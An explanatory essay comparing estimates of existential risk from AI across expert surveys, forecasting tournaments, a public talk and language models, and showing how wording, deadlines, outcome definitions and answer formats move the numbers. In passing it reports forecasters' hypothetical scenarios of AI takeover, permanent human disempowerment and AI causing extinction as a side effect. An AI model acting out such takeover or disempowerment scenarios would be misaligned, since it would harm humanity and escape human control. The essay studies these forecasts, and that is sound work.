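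Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. On the impact question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. Had all 492 answered it too, more than nine in ten of them would have needed to answer under 5% to bring the median below 5%. That is possible but unlikely, since only 42% of those who did answer the question gave less than 5%. Roughly 15,000 others received an invitation and never opened the survey, and this kind of calculation can't rule out that their views differ. However, the invitation was vague, which makes it less likely that they stayed away because of their views.

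There is good evidence that a typical respondent answered about 5%, at least for extinction and disempowerment combined, but the evidence for more exact claims is weaker. Whether "half of AI researchers" see a risk of at least 10% depends on which question is used. Some critics also suspect that people who write 5% mean a far smaller number.

### Critics of the questions

Scientific American collected objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and complained that respondents had to assume in some of them that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

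He is right that a conditional estimate can sound like a forecast once someone drops the condition. In this survey, however, only the impact question was conditional on HLMI arriving, and it had the lowest mean of the four. The 5% median for extinction or disempowerment came from questions where respondents could assume that HLMI never arrives.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI systems could do or when they would exist. He also thought such vague notions were dangerous because they distract from urgent present problems. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret but might not make them less alarming. Researchers gave the highest numbers to the loss-of-control question, which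 comes closest to naming a mechanism.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. Her second point is partly correct. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of those who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about the same as the 58% for all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% did. AI Impacts has a weaker answer to her first point. Results from the four venues it added in 2023 were similar to those from the original two, but none of the four specializes in ethics.

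Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and now treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace replied that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ, she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. She also says that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

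Dietterich's broadest objection is that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace more or less agrees, and regards the answers as rough guesses that should prompt more serious study. She thinks they are still worth having because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey shows that this is false, and the exact percentage isn't very important for that purpose.

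### The same question put to others

Since early 2026, three other groups have answered the general question or a similar one. The groups were not randomly assigned, so the differences between their answers combine the effects of wording, date, format and beliefs.

| Respondents | Date | Changes from the general question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | (original) | 5% | 16.2% |
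| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Any cause; before 2100; not necessarily "severe" | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before a talk | March 2026 | AI development "largely unimpeded"; seven preset ranges | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| The same audience afterwards | March 2026 | As before the talk | 60–80% | 56.9% |
| Language models | November 2026 | Same question, with added requests for an interval and a likely cause | 10% | 10.2% |

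The safety leaders were 59 people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for senior people working on AI safety and other existential risks. The organizers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. This resembles the 100-year question, for which the researchers' median was 5%. The summit question's deadline was about 25 years closer, which should lower the answers, but it didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics counted too. It also left out the word "severe".

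Comments from the attendees show differences that a single probability for the combined outcome doesn't capture. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if there were no humans like those of today. A third expected most of the risk of full extinction to come from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. These attendees could have given different percentages even if they agreed about what will happen.

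Still, the difference in wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 5% and 25%. The organizers had invited people who work on existential risk, and most people choose that work because they already consider the risk high. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The Harvard audience had come to a public talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. The survey asked the general question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are business-as-usual estimates. It also replaced the free answer with seven ranges, only two of which lie entirely below 20%. A person who would have written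 5% had to choose between the two lowest options, which might have made that answer look extreme.

Both changes probably raised the numbers. Kestin and Soares mention them as possible reasons for the gap with AI researchers, along with the audience's interest in the talk and the progress of AI since 2023. A simple test of the added instruction would be to give it to a random half of a single group. Without that test, readers can't tell how much of the 45-point gap between the medians comes from the assumption and how much from the audience.

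The audience's answers before and after the event are easier to compare, because the question stayed the same. After about an hour of talk, discussion and audience questions, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 a lower one, and 54 the same one as before. The mean rose by about 6 points, slightly more than the largest gap between the means of the three extinction wordings in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed to the rise. The increases were largest among people who had known little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, two chose a lower range and none chose a higher one.

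The last group consists of language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the general question word for word to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. At default settings, the models' median was 10%, twice the researchers' median. Their mean was 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%, because few models gave extreme answers. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and averaging each model's answers over the five runs narrowed the spread a little further.

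More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. A typical cheap model gave about 7%, and a typical expensive one gave 13%. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. If the researchers had agreed, their answers to the general and loss-of-control questions should have been nearly identical.

The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The AI Impacts results had been public for almost three years by then, so some of the models may have learned their answer from the same survey that the question came from.

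## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: mass death against extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about extinction by itself, which AI Impacts never did, and also asked the same people about a disaster that most of humanity would survive. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, Williams counts 89 as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and only about 30 of them answered as AI experts.

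### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 59 questions, and participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and everyone then submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

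Forecasting tournaments usually reward the most accurate predictions, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had named slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. For dates after 2030, the XPT instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and they scored better the more accurate those predictions were. The XPT also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

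Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other people think, even if those people are wrong. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

### Changing the outcome and changing the group

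The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which in 2022 would have meant about 800 million people. It counted extinction as having happened if the population fell below 5,000. From a population of eight billion, that would require more than 99.9999% of people to die. These were the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
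|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing one median by another gives the size of each effect:

| Comparison | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe ÷ extinction, superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
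| Catastrophe ÷ extinction, AI experts | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| AI experts ÷ superforecasters, catastrophe | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI experts ÷ superforecasters, extinction | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

For 2100, the estimates vary nearly as much by outcome as by group, so figures quoted without their definitions are easy to misread. For example, the AI experts' 3% is for extinction and the superforecasters' 2.13% is for catastrophe, but without those labels the two groups might seem to almost agree.

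The time horizon has a larger effect than either. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the experts' extinction forecast by 150 and the superforecasters' by 3,800. The ratios for 2030 are less reliable than the others, though, because it is hard to distinguish a belief that the chance is one in a million from a belief that it is one in 100,000.

Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thinks an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. For 2100, the result is 3/12, or 25%, for the experts and 0.38/2.13, or about 18%, for the superforecasters. The estimate is rough because a ratio of medians need not match any individual's beliefs, and a slow extinction might never meet the five-year test. Still, the similar results suggest that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe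 this century. For 2050, the results are 22% and 4%, so over that shorter period the groups also seem to disagree about how bad a catastrophe would get.

The threshold changes which danger looks worst. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. They apparently thought that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, but were less sure that an AI disaster would.

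Differences between respondents can't explain the threshold effect, because the same people answered about both outcomes, but they can explain the group effect. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about the end of the world.

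Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

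The pattern is different among the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. Their median estimates for catastrophe by 2100 were 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, and those for extinction were 0.088% and 0.24%. The medians for catastrophe were 12 to 21 times those for extinction, while the experts' medians were less than three times the superforecasters'. But this top fifth included only five experts, and the scoring could favor people with typical opinions if participants tend to assume that others think as they do.

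### What neither threshold counts

Under these two definitions, a disaster that killed 11% of humanity and one that killed 99% would both count as catastrophes but not as extinctions.

The most important outcome the two questions omit is permanent disempowerment. If AI systems took control permanently without killing anyone, both questions would resolve as "no", while a disaster that left people in control could still count as a catastrophe. The AI experts' figures, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, therefore don't measure how likely they thought it was that humans would lose control. That probability could be higher or lower than both figures.

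In support of low forecasts, one team argued that if AI systems did involve themselves in human affairs, they would probably aim "to control and not destroy", because people could be useful to them. That is a good reason to lower an estimate of mass death, but it could also be a reason to raise an estimate of disempowerment.

The extinction threshold may also count some futures that not everyone would regard as doom. Williams reports that a related question, about the year of human extinction, defined "humans" as biological creatures descended from people alive in 2022, able to have children with them, or recognizable to biologists as members of the genus *Homo*. The worthwhile machine successors that Greaves considers would not be human under this definition.

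The organizers probably chose deaths because people can count them. A demographer could tell, at least roughly, whether a tenth of humanity had died, but no one can observe that a loss of control is permanent. Deaths also suit reciprocal scoring, which asks participants to predict other people's answers. To do that, they have to know how those people understand the question, and a vague term such as "disempowerment" would have left them partly guessing at interpretations. However, the tournament's two outcomes leave out part of what "existential risk" in its title refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up that asked about existential catastrophe directly.

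### When AI counted as the cause

For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Deaths from an asteroid would not count, and the tournament had separate questions about other sources such as nuclear weapons. This wording required AI to cause the outcome, but did not require an AI system to have intended it. The detailed rules are in an appendix to the tournament report, and the teams' written arguments show that some participants understood "cause" broadly.

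Even with a shared definition of the outcome, some forecasters may have considered more causes than others. One team included narrow AI used in already dangerous areas, such as war and work with pathogens. Another imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and starts a nuclear war without its makers' knowledge. Many forecasters mentioned a pathogen that an AI system develops or releases, by accident or on purpose. Other participants wrote mainly about motive and argued that AI systems would not have any ill intent, an argument that doesn't apply to accidents.

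A catastrophe can also have two causes. If an AI system started a nuclear war, the deaths could plausibly count under both the AI question and the nuclear one, so adding the probabilities for separate causes might count the same war twice.

In a later survey, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, had arisen by 2070. The question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction. The superforecasters' median was 1%, while the same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their forecast, but the two questions also differed in whether they specified the cause.

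But the survey question, as she quotes it, doesn't require AI to cause the extinction. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%, with no assumption about AGI. Taken literally, the two answers suggest that assuming AGI made hardly any difference. Many respondents may still have taken the question to be about AI, but we can't attribute the fourfold increase to the AGI condition alone.

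### The last 5,000 people

The forecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe mostly for practical reasons. One team said the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and estimated that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the extinction threshold. These tribes don't depend on power grids or supply chains, so the collapse of civilization would not necessarily kill them.

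Several teams added that an AI system would have no reason to kill everyone. People in remote villages could not switch it off or compete with it, and one team compared them to raccoons, which nobody would expect an AI to exterminate. Military powers would also fight back while the system was still trying to take control of mines and factories.

These arguments are strongest if an AI would have to hunt people down. Forecasters with higher estimates described ways in which everyone could die as a side effect. An AI system might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Living somewhere remote would offer little protection against either. These forecasters also expected advanced AI to invent technologies that nobody has thought of yet. That claim is hard to refute, but it gives little help in choosing between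 estimates of 0.1% and 10%.

The other main dispute was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period. That affects the chances of both catastrophe and extinction, so it probably explains more of the gap between the groups than of the gap between the two outcomes. Doubters pointed to a history of failed predictions about AI and thought that further breakthroughs were needed. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than expected. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

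### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
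| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. For example, both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

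The results weaken one reason for the superforecasters' extinction forecast, the expectation that AI would advance slowly, but they don't show that the forecast was too low. Extinction risk also depends on what advanced AI would do once it existed, and a mathematics benchmark provides very little evidence about that. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, below the 3% that the AI experts gave without the assumption. The superforecasters might go higher if AGI came much earlier than 2070, because there would be more years for something to go wrong. Their estimate rose to 3% when the survey extended the deadline to 2200.

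The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions held different views about long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions gives no reason so far to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

More questions resolve in 2030, but the extinction forecasts for that year will provide almost no evidence about which group is right. Experts gave humanity a 99.98% chance of surviving until then and superforecasters gave it 99.9999%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.0002. A question on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists should be more informative, since superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, but it will mainly test their views about the speed of AI progress.

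## Skeptics and concerned forecasters asked about 2100 and the next thousand years

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament barely changed each other's minds, and some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent long enough on AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

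The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and expected them to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organizers chose the two groups to be far apart, so the size of the gap between them does not show how common either view is. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read, argued on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position.

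The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Either of two outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

This is much narrower than Bostrom's definition. If AI systems took permanent control but kept a few million people alive and the economy growing, the answer would be "no". But the rule about causes was broad. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. One skeptic, called Blake in the report, applied the same rule to a question about mass death. Blake found it hard to think of any such disaster, other than an asteroid impact, that wouldn't involve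 AI in a major way.

### Twenty points apart

At the start, the median skeptic gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The skeptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% (one in a million) to 2%, just below the lowest final forecast among concerned participants, 2.4%.

Persuasion explains little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them mentioned how governments and the public were responding to AI. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The question didn't specify how much preventive effort to assume, so participants included whatever they expected, and their estimates fell when they came to expect more.

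Other revisions came from how the question defined the outcome. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without making humans extinct. This participant put 10% on a kind of takeover that the question didn't count, and was no more optimistic about humans keeping control. A skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later. The skeptic then lowered the estimate to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity.

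Commenters on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about what to infer from the skeptics' steady views. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued that if careful people study a long argument for many hours and remain unmoved, the argument is probably weak. A participant in the 2023 project replied that the institute had picked these people because they disagreed with the argument. That reply greatly weakens the inference. The less selective 2022 tournament gives the inference some support, but its participants had far less time to spend on AI.

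### A longer period and a wider set of outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider cluster of bad outcomes, which covered extinction through AI, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The well-being figure is how people in the median country rate their own lives, which was recently about 5.7, in Bolivia. The falls in population and well-being did not have to be permanent.

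For the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, presented this as a sign that even some skeptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". That is fair if "catastrophe" includes widespread misery. But a reader who sees 0.12% and 30% could easily attribute the whole difference to the extra nine centuries, when the outcome had also changed.

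The survey also asked about the cluster by 2100, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any outcome in the cluster by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the cluster by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

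Only the last two rows show the effect of the time horizon alone, because they come from the same survey and concern the same outcomes. Extending the deadline to 3023 quadruples the skeptics' estimate but hardly changes the concerned group's, so the two estimates move closer on either measure.

Widening the outcome has a less clear effect. The skeptics' estimate for 2100 rises by a factor of about 63, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from 167 to 4.6, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrank with longer horizons and broader outcomes, but for broader outcomes only the ratio shrank. Part of the change may also come from the survey's format, since it asked people to divide their probability among eleven possible futures.

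The two groups also fear different outcomes, despite their similar totals. For 2100, the concerned group's largest figure within the cluster was 12%, for powerful AI intentionally causing extinction. The skeptics' median for that was about 0.02%. The skeptics' largest figure was 4%, twice the concerned group's, for people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. The institute didn't ask about extinction alone by 3023, so the skeptics' 30% could be mostly misery or temporary population loss. The two groups may disagree about extinction over a thousand years almost as much as they do about 2100.

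### When AI displaces humans

To cover AI takeover, the institute asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this description, AI would also need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

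On the same reading, a typical concerned participant thought displacement was more likely than not by 2045, but gave existential catastrophe only a 20% chance by 2100. Anyone who counts displacement as doom could therefore report a p(doom) above 50% by 2045 for this group.

But displacement need not be bad. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regret it, and people might willingly hand control to systems that served them well. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that their wording may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. For the question to measure disempowerment, it would also need to specify that humans had lost control against their wishes and couldn't get it back.

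### How arrival dates enter an estimate

An estimate with a deadline depends partly on when a person expects HLMI to arrive. If C and H stand for a catastrophe and the arrival of HLMI, both by the deadline, then:

P(C) = P(H) × P(C given H) + P(not H) × P(C given not H)

The last term covers catastrophes from weaker AI systems, in futures where HLMI doesn't arrive in time.

Suppose two invented forecasters, Lena and Omar, agree that HLMI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the catastrophe would follow soon after its arrival, and that weaker AI poses no such risk. They disagree only about when HLMI will arrive:

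| Deadline | Lena: HLMI arrives | Omar: HLMI arrives | Lena: catastrophe | Omar: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 60% | 6% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 2060 | 80% | 30% | 16% | 6% |
| 2100 | 90% | 80% | 18% | 16% |

Lena's and Omar's estimates differ tenfold for 2040 but are nearly the same for 2100. A reader who saw only the 2040 figures might take Lena for a pessimist and Omar for a skeptic. If both also gave weaker AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in futures without HLMI, their figures for 2040 would be 12.4% and 2.1%. The added risk raises Omar's estimate much more because he doesn't expect HLMI by then.

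The example also assumes that disaster follows HLMI quickly. If disaster took ten years to develop, HLMI that arrived in 2035 would add nothing to the figure for 2040. James, a skeptic in the 2023 project, expected delays first in building the technology, then in its becoming misaligned, and then in its killing everyone. James's view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

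The two groups in the study were apparently the reverse of Lena and Omar. Both thought that "powerful AI", which outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably exist by 2100. The skeptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. If all the risk comes from such systems, dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of arrival gives a rough conditional risk:

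- Skeptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

On these figures, the date of arrival explains almost none of the gap for 2100, but that result depends partly on the milestone. If the condition were that AI had displaced humans, timing would explain much of the gap, because the groups' median dates for that are 405 years apart. Skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks might take much longer, that AI would also need physical abilities, and that people might choose not to deploy it widely.

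More recent forecasts by experts and superforecasters differ little in timing, at least for one milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The two groups could still disagree about whether it will happen this century, because the question assumes it will.

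### Conditions that carry information

A condition can also change an estimate because it is evidence about the world. The 2023 participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe assuming that, in some year by 2070, the world economy grows to at least 15% above its previous peak. Ten thought the risk would then be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference.

Two concerned participants show why:

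| Participant | Chance of such growth | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Vincent reasoned that AI able to produce such growth could also do great harm. Stella thought such growth would be good news, partly because she had read the detailed rules, which excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. She reasoned that growth under those rules would mean people had learned to control very capable systems.

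Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated conditions as evidence in this way, rather than considering what the event itself would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute now also uses conditions to study the speed of AI progress. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters answered many questions under specific scenarios of AI progress. Their answers partly show how much risk they think rapid progress would add.

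### From a yearly risk to a century

If the risk is the same every year, humanity has to survive each year in turn. With a yearly risk r, the risk over n years is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years approximates the total risk well only when the total is small. For a risk of 1% a year over a century, it would wrongly give 100%. A total risk R over n years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), so a 20% risk over a century is about 0.22% a year, or 2.2% a decade.

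Neither group in the 2023 study expected a constant risk. The institute asked for the probability of the cluster of bad outcomes in three separate periods. Dividing each answer by the chance of reaching that period without such an outcome, and spreading the result evenly over the years, gives the following:

| Period | Skeptics, whole period | Skeptics, per year | Concerned, whole period | Concerned, per year |
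|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 0.14% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.002% |

These figures are rough because they combine medians. For instance, the skeptics' answers for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. Even so, the concerned group's yearly risk clearly falls after 2100, to less than a tenth of its earlier level, while the skeptics' peaks in the 22nd century. If each group's risk for this century had continued at the same rate, the total by 3023 would have been about 64% for the skeptics and above 99% for the concerned group.

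The risk from AI plausibly varies over time. It depends on when dangerous systems arrive, and it may be highest while AI is overtaking humans. One skeptic raised an estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%, largely out of worry about a period in which AI systems exert growing control but are not yet clearly superior. The risk could fall after that because people had learned to build safe systems, or because safe systems guarded against dangerous ones.

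A forecaster's own uncertainty has a similar effect, even if the true risk never changes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk every year, while another is sure that the risk is 1% every year. Both would estimate a 1% risk for the first year and nearly the same risk as each other for the first decade. Over a century, however, the first forecaster's estimate comes to about 43% and the second's to about 63%. The first estimate grows more slowly because each year without disaster makes the harmless case more likely. It can never pass 50% however long the period, while the second eventually approaches 100%.

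## Percentages against odds: the answer format experiment

Nearly all the estimates so far were percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament, and their answers were hundreds of thousands of times smaller when it asked for odds instead.

The institute first asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it gave respondents from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in a value for X so that a given risk had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. The medians were:

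| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage | Odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The factor of 750,000 that circulates online therefore applies to extinction from any cause. Some accounts compare the 5% from one row with the 1 in 30 million from the other, which doubles the factor.

In the tournament, changing either the outcome or the group changed the 2100 medians for AI by less than a factor of ten. The graduates' answers changed far more, and a difference between groups can't explain this because both surveys drew on the same sample. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

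### Two sets of implausible answers

Taken literally, the graduates' median odds make human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. They also look too low beside estimates of the risk from natural hazards. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed those estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Tournament experts gave a 0.004% chance (1 in 25,000) of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other causes outside human control, and superforecasters gave nearly the same figure. The experts' estimate is 600 times the graduates' odds for all causes combined, including AI and nuclear war.

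The graduates' answers to other questions in the first survey were strange too. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500 and their median number of people still to be born was 9 billion. That works out to about 19 million births a year until 2500, a seventh of today's figure. The institute didn't ask for reasons, so nobody knows what the respondents were assuming. One reader suggested that they had imagined an extinction scenario and written down its year, without considering how likely it was.

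### What could have moved the answers

Rounding alone can't explain the difference between 1 in 15 million and 5%. People asked for a percentage may think of whole numbers and round a tiny risk up to 1%, which would inflate many small estimates but not raise them to 5%. The survey also accepted fractions of a percent, and the graduates' median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.001%. Superforecasters also answered in percentages, and their nonzero estimates for extinction by AI by 2100 differed by a factor of up to 100 billion.

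The examples may have had a larger effect by acting as anchors, numbers that pull later answers towards them. Both median odds are slightly longer than 1 in 10 million, the figure for becoming president. Someone who felt that extinction was less likely than that might have picked somewhat longer odds. Percentages may have anchors too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that people usually meet percentages in contexts such as elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries.

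Comparisons can also help people judge unlikely events. Psychologists call a list of comparison risks a risk ladder, and *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* describes three studies of whether ladders make estimates of such events more consistent and accurate. Choosing the comparisons is difficult because a ladder made up mostly of rare events could lead people to assume that extinction is rare too.

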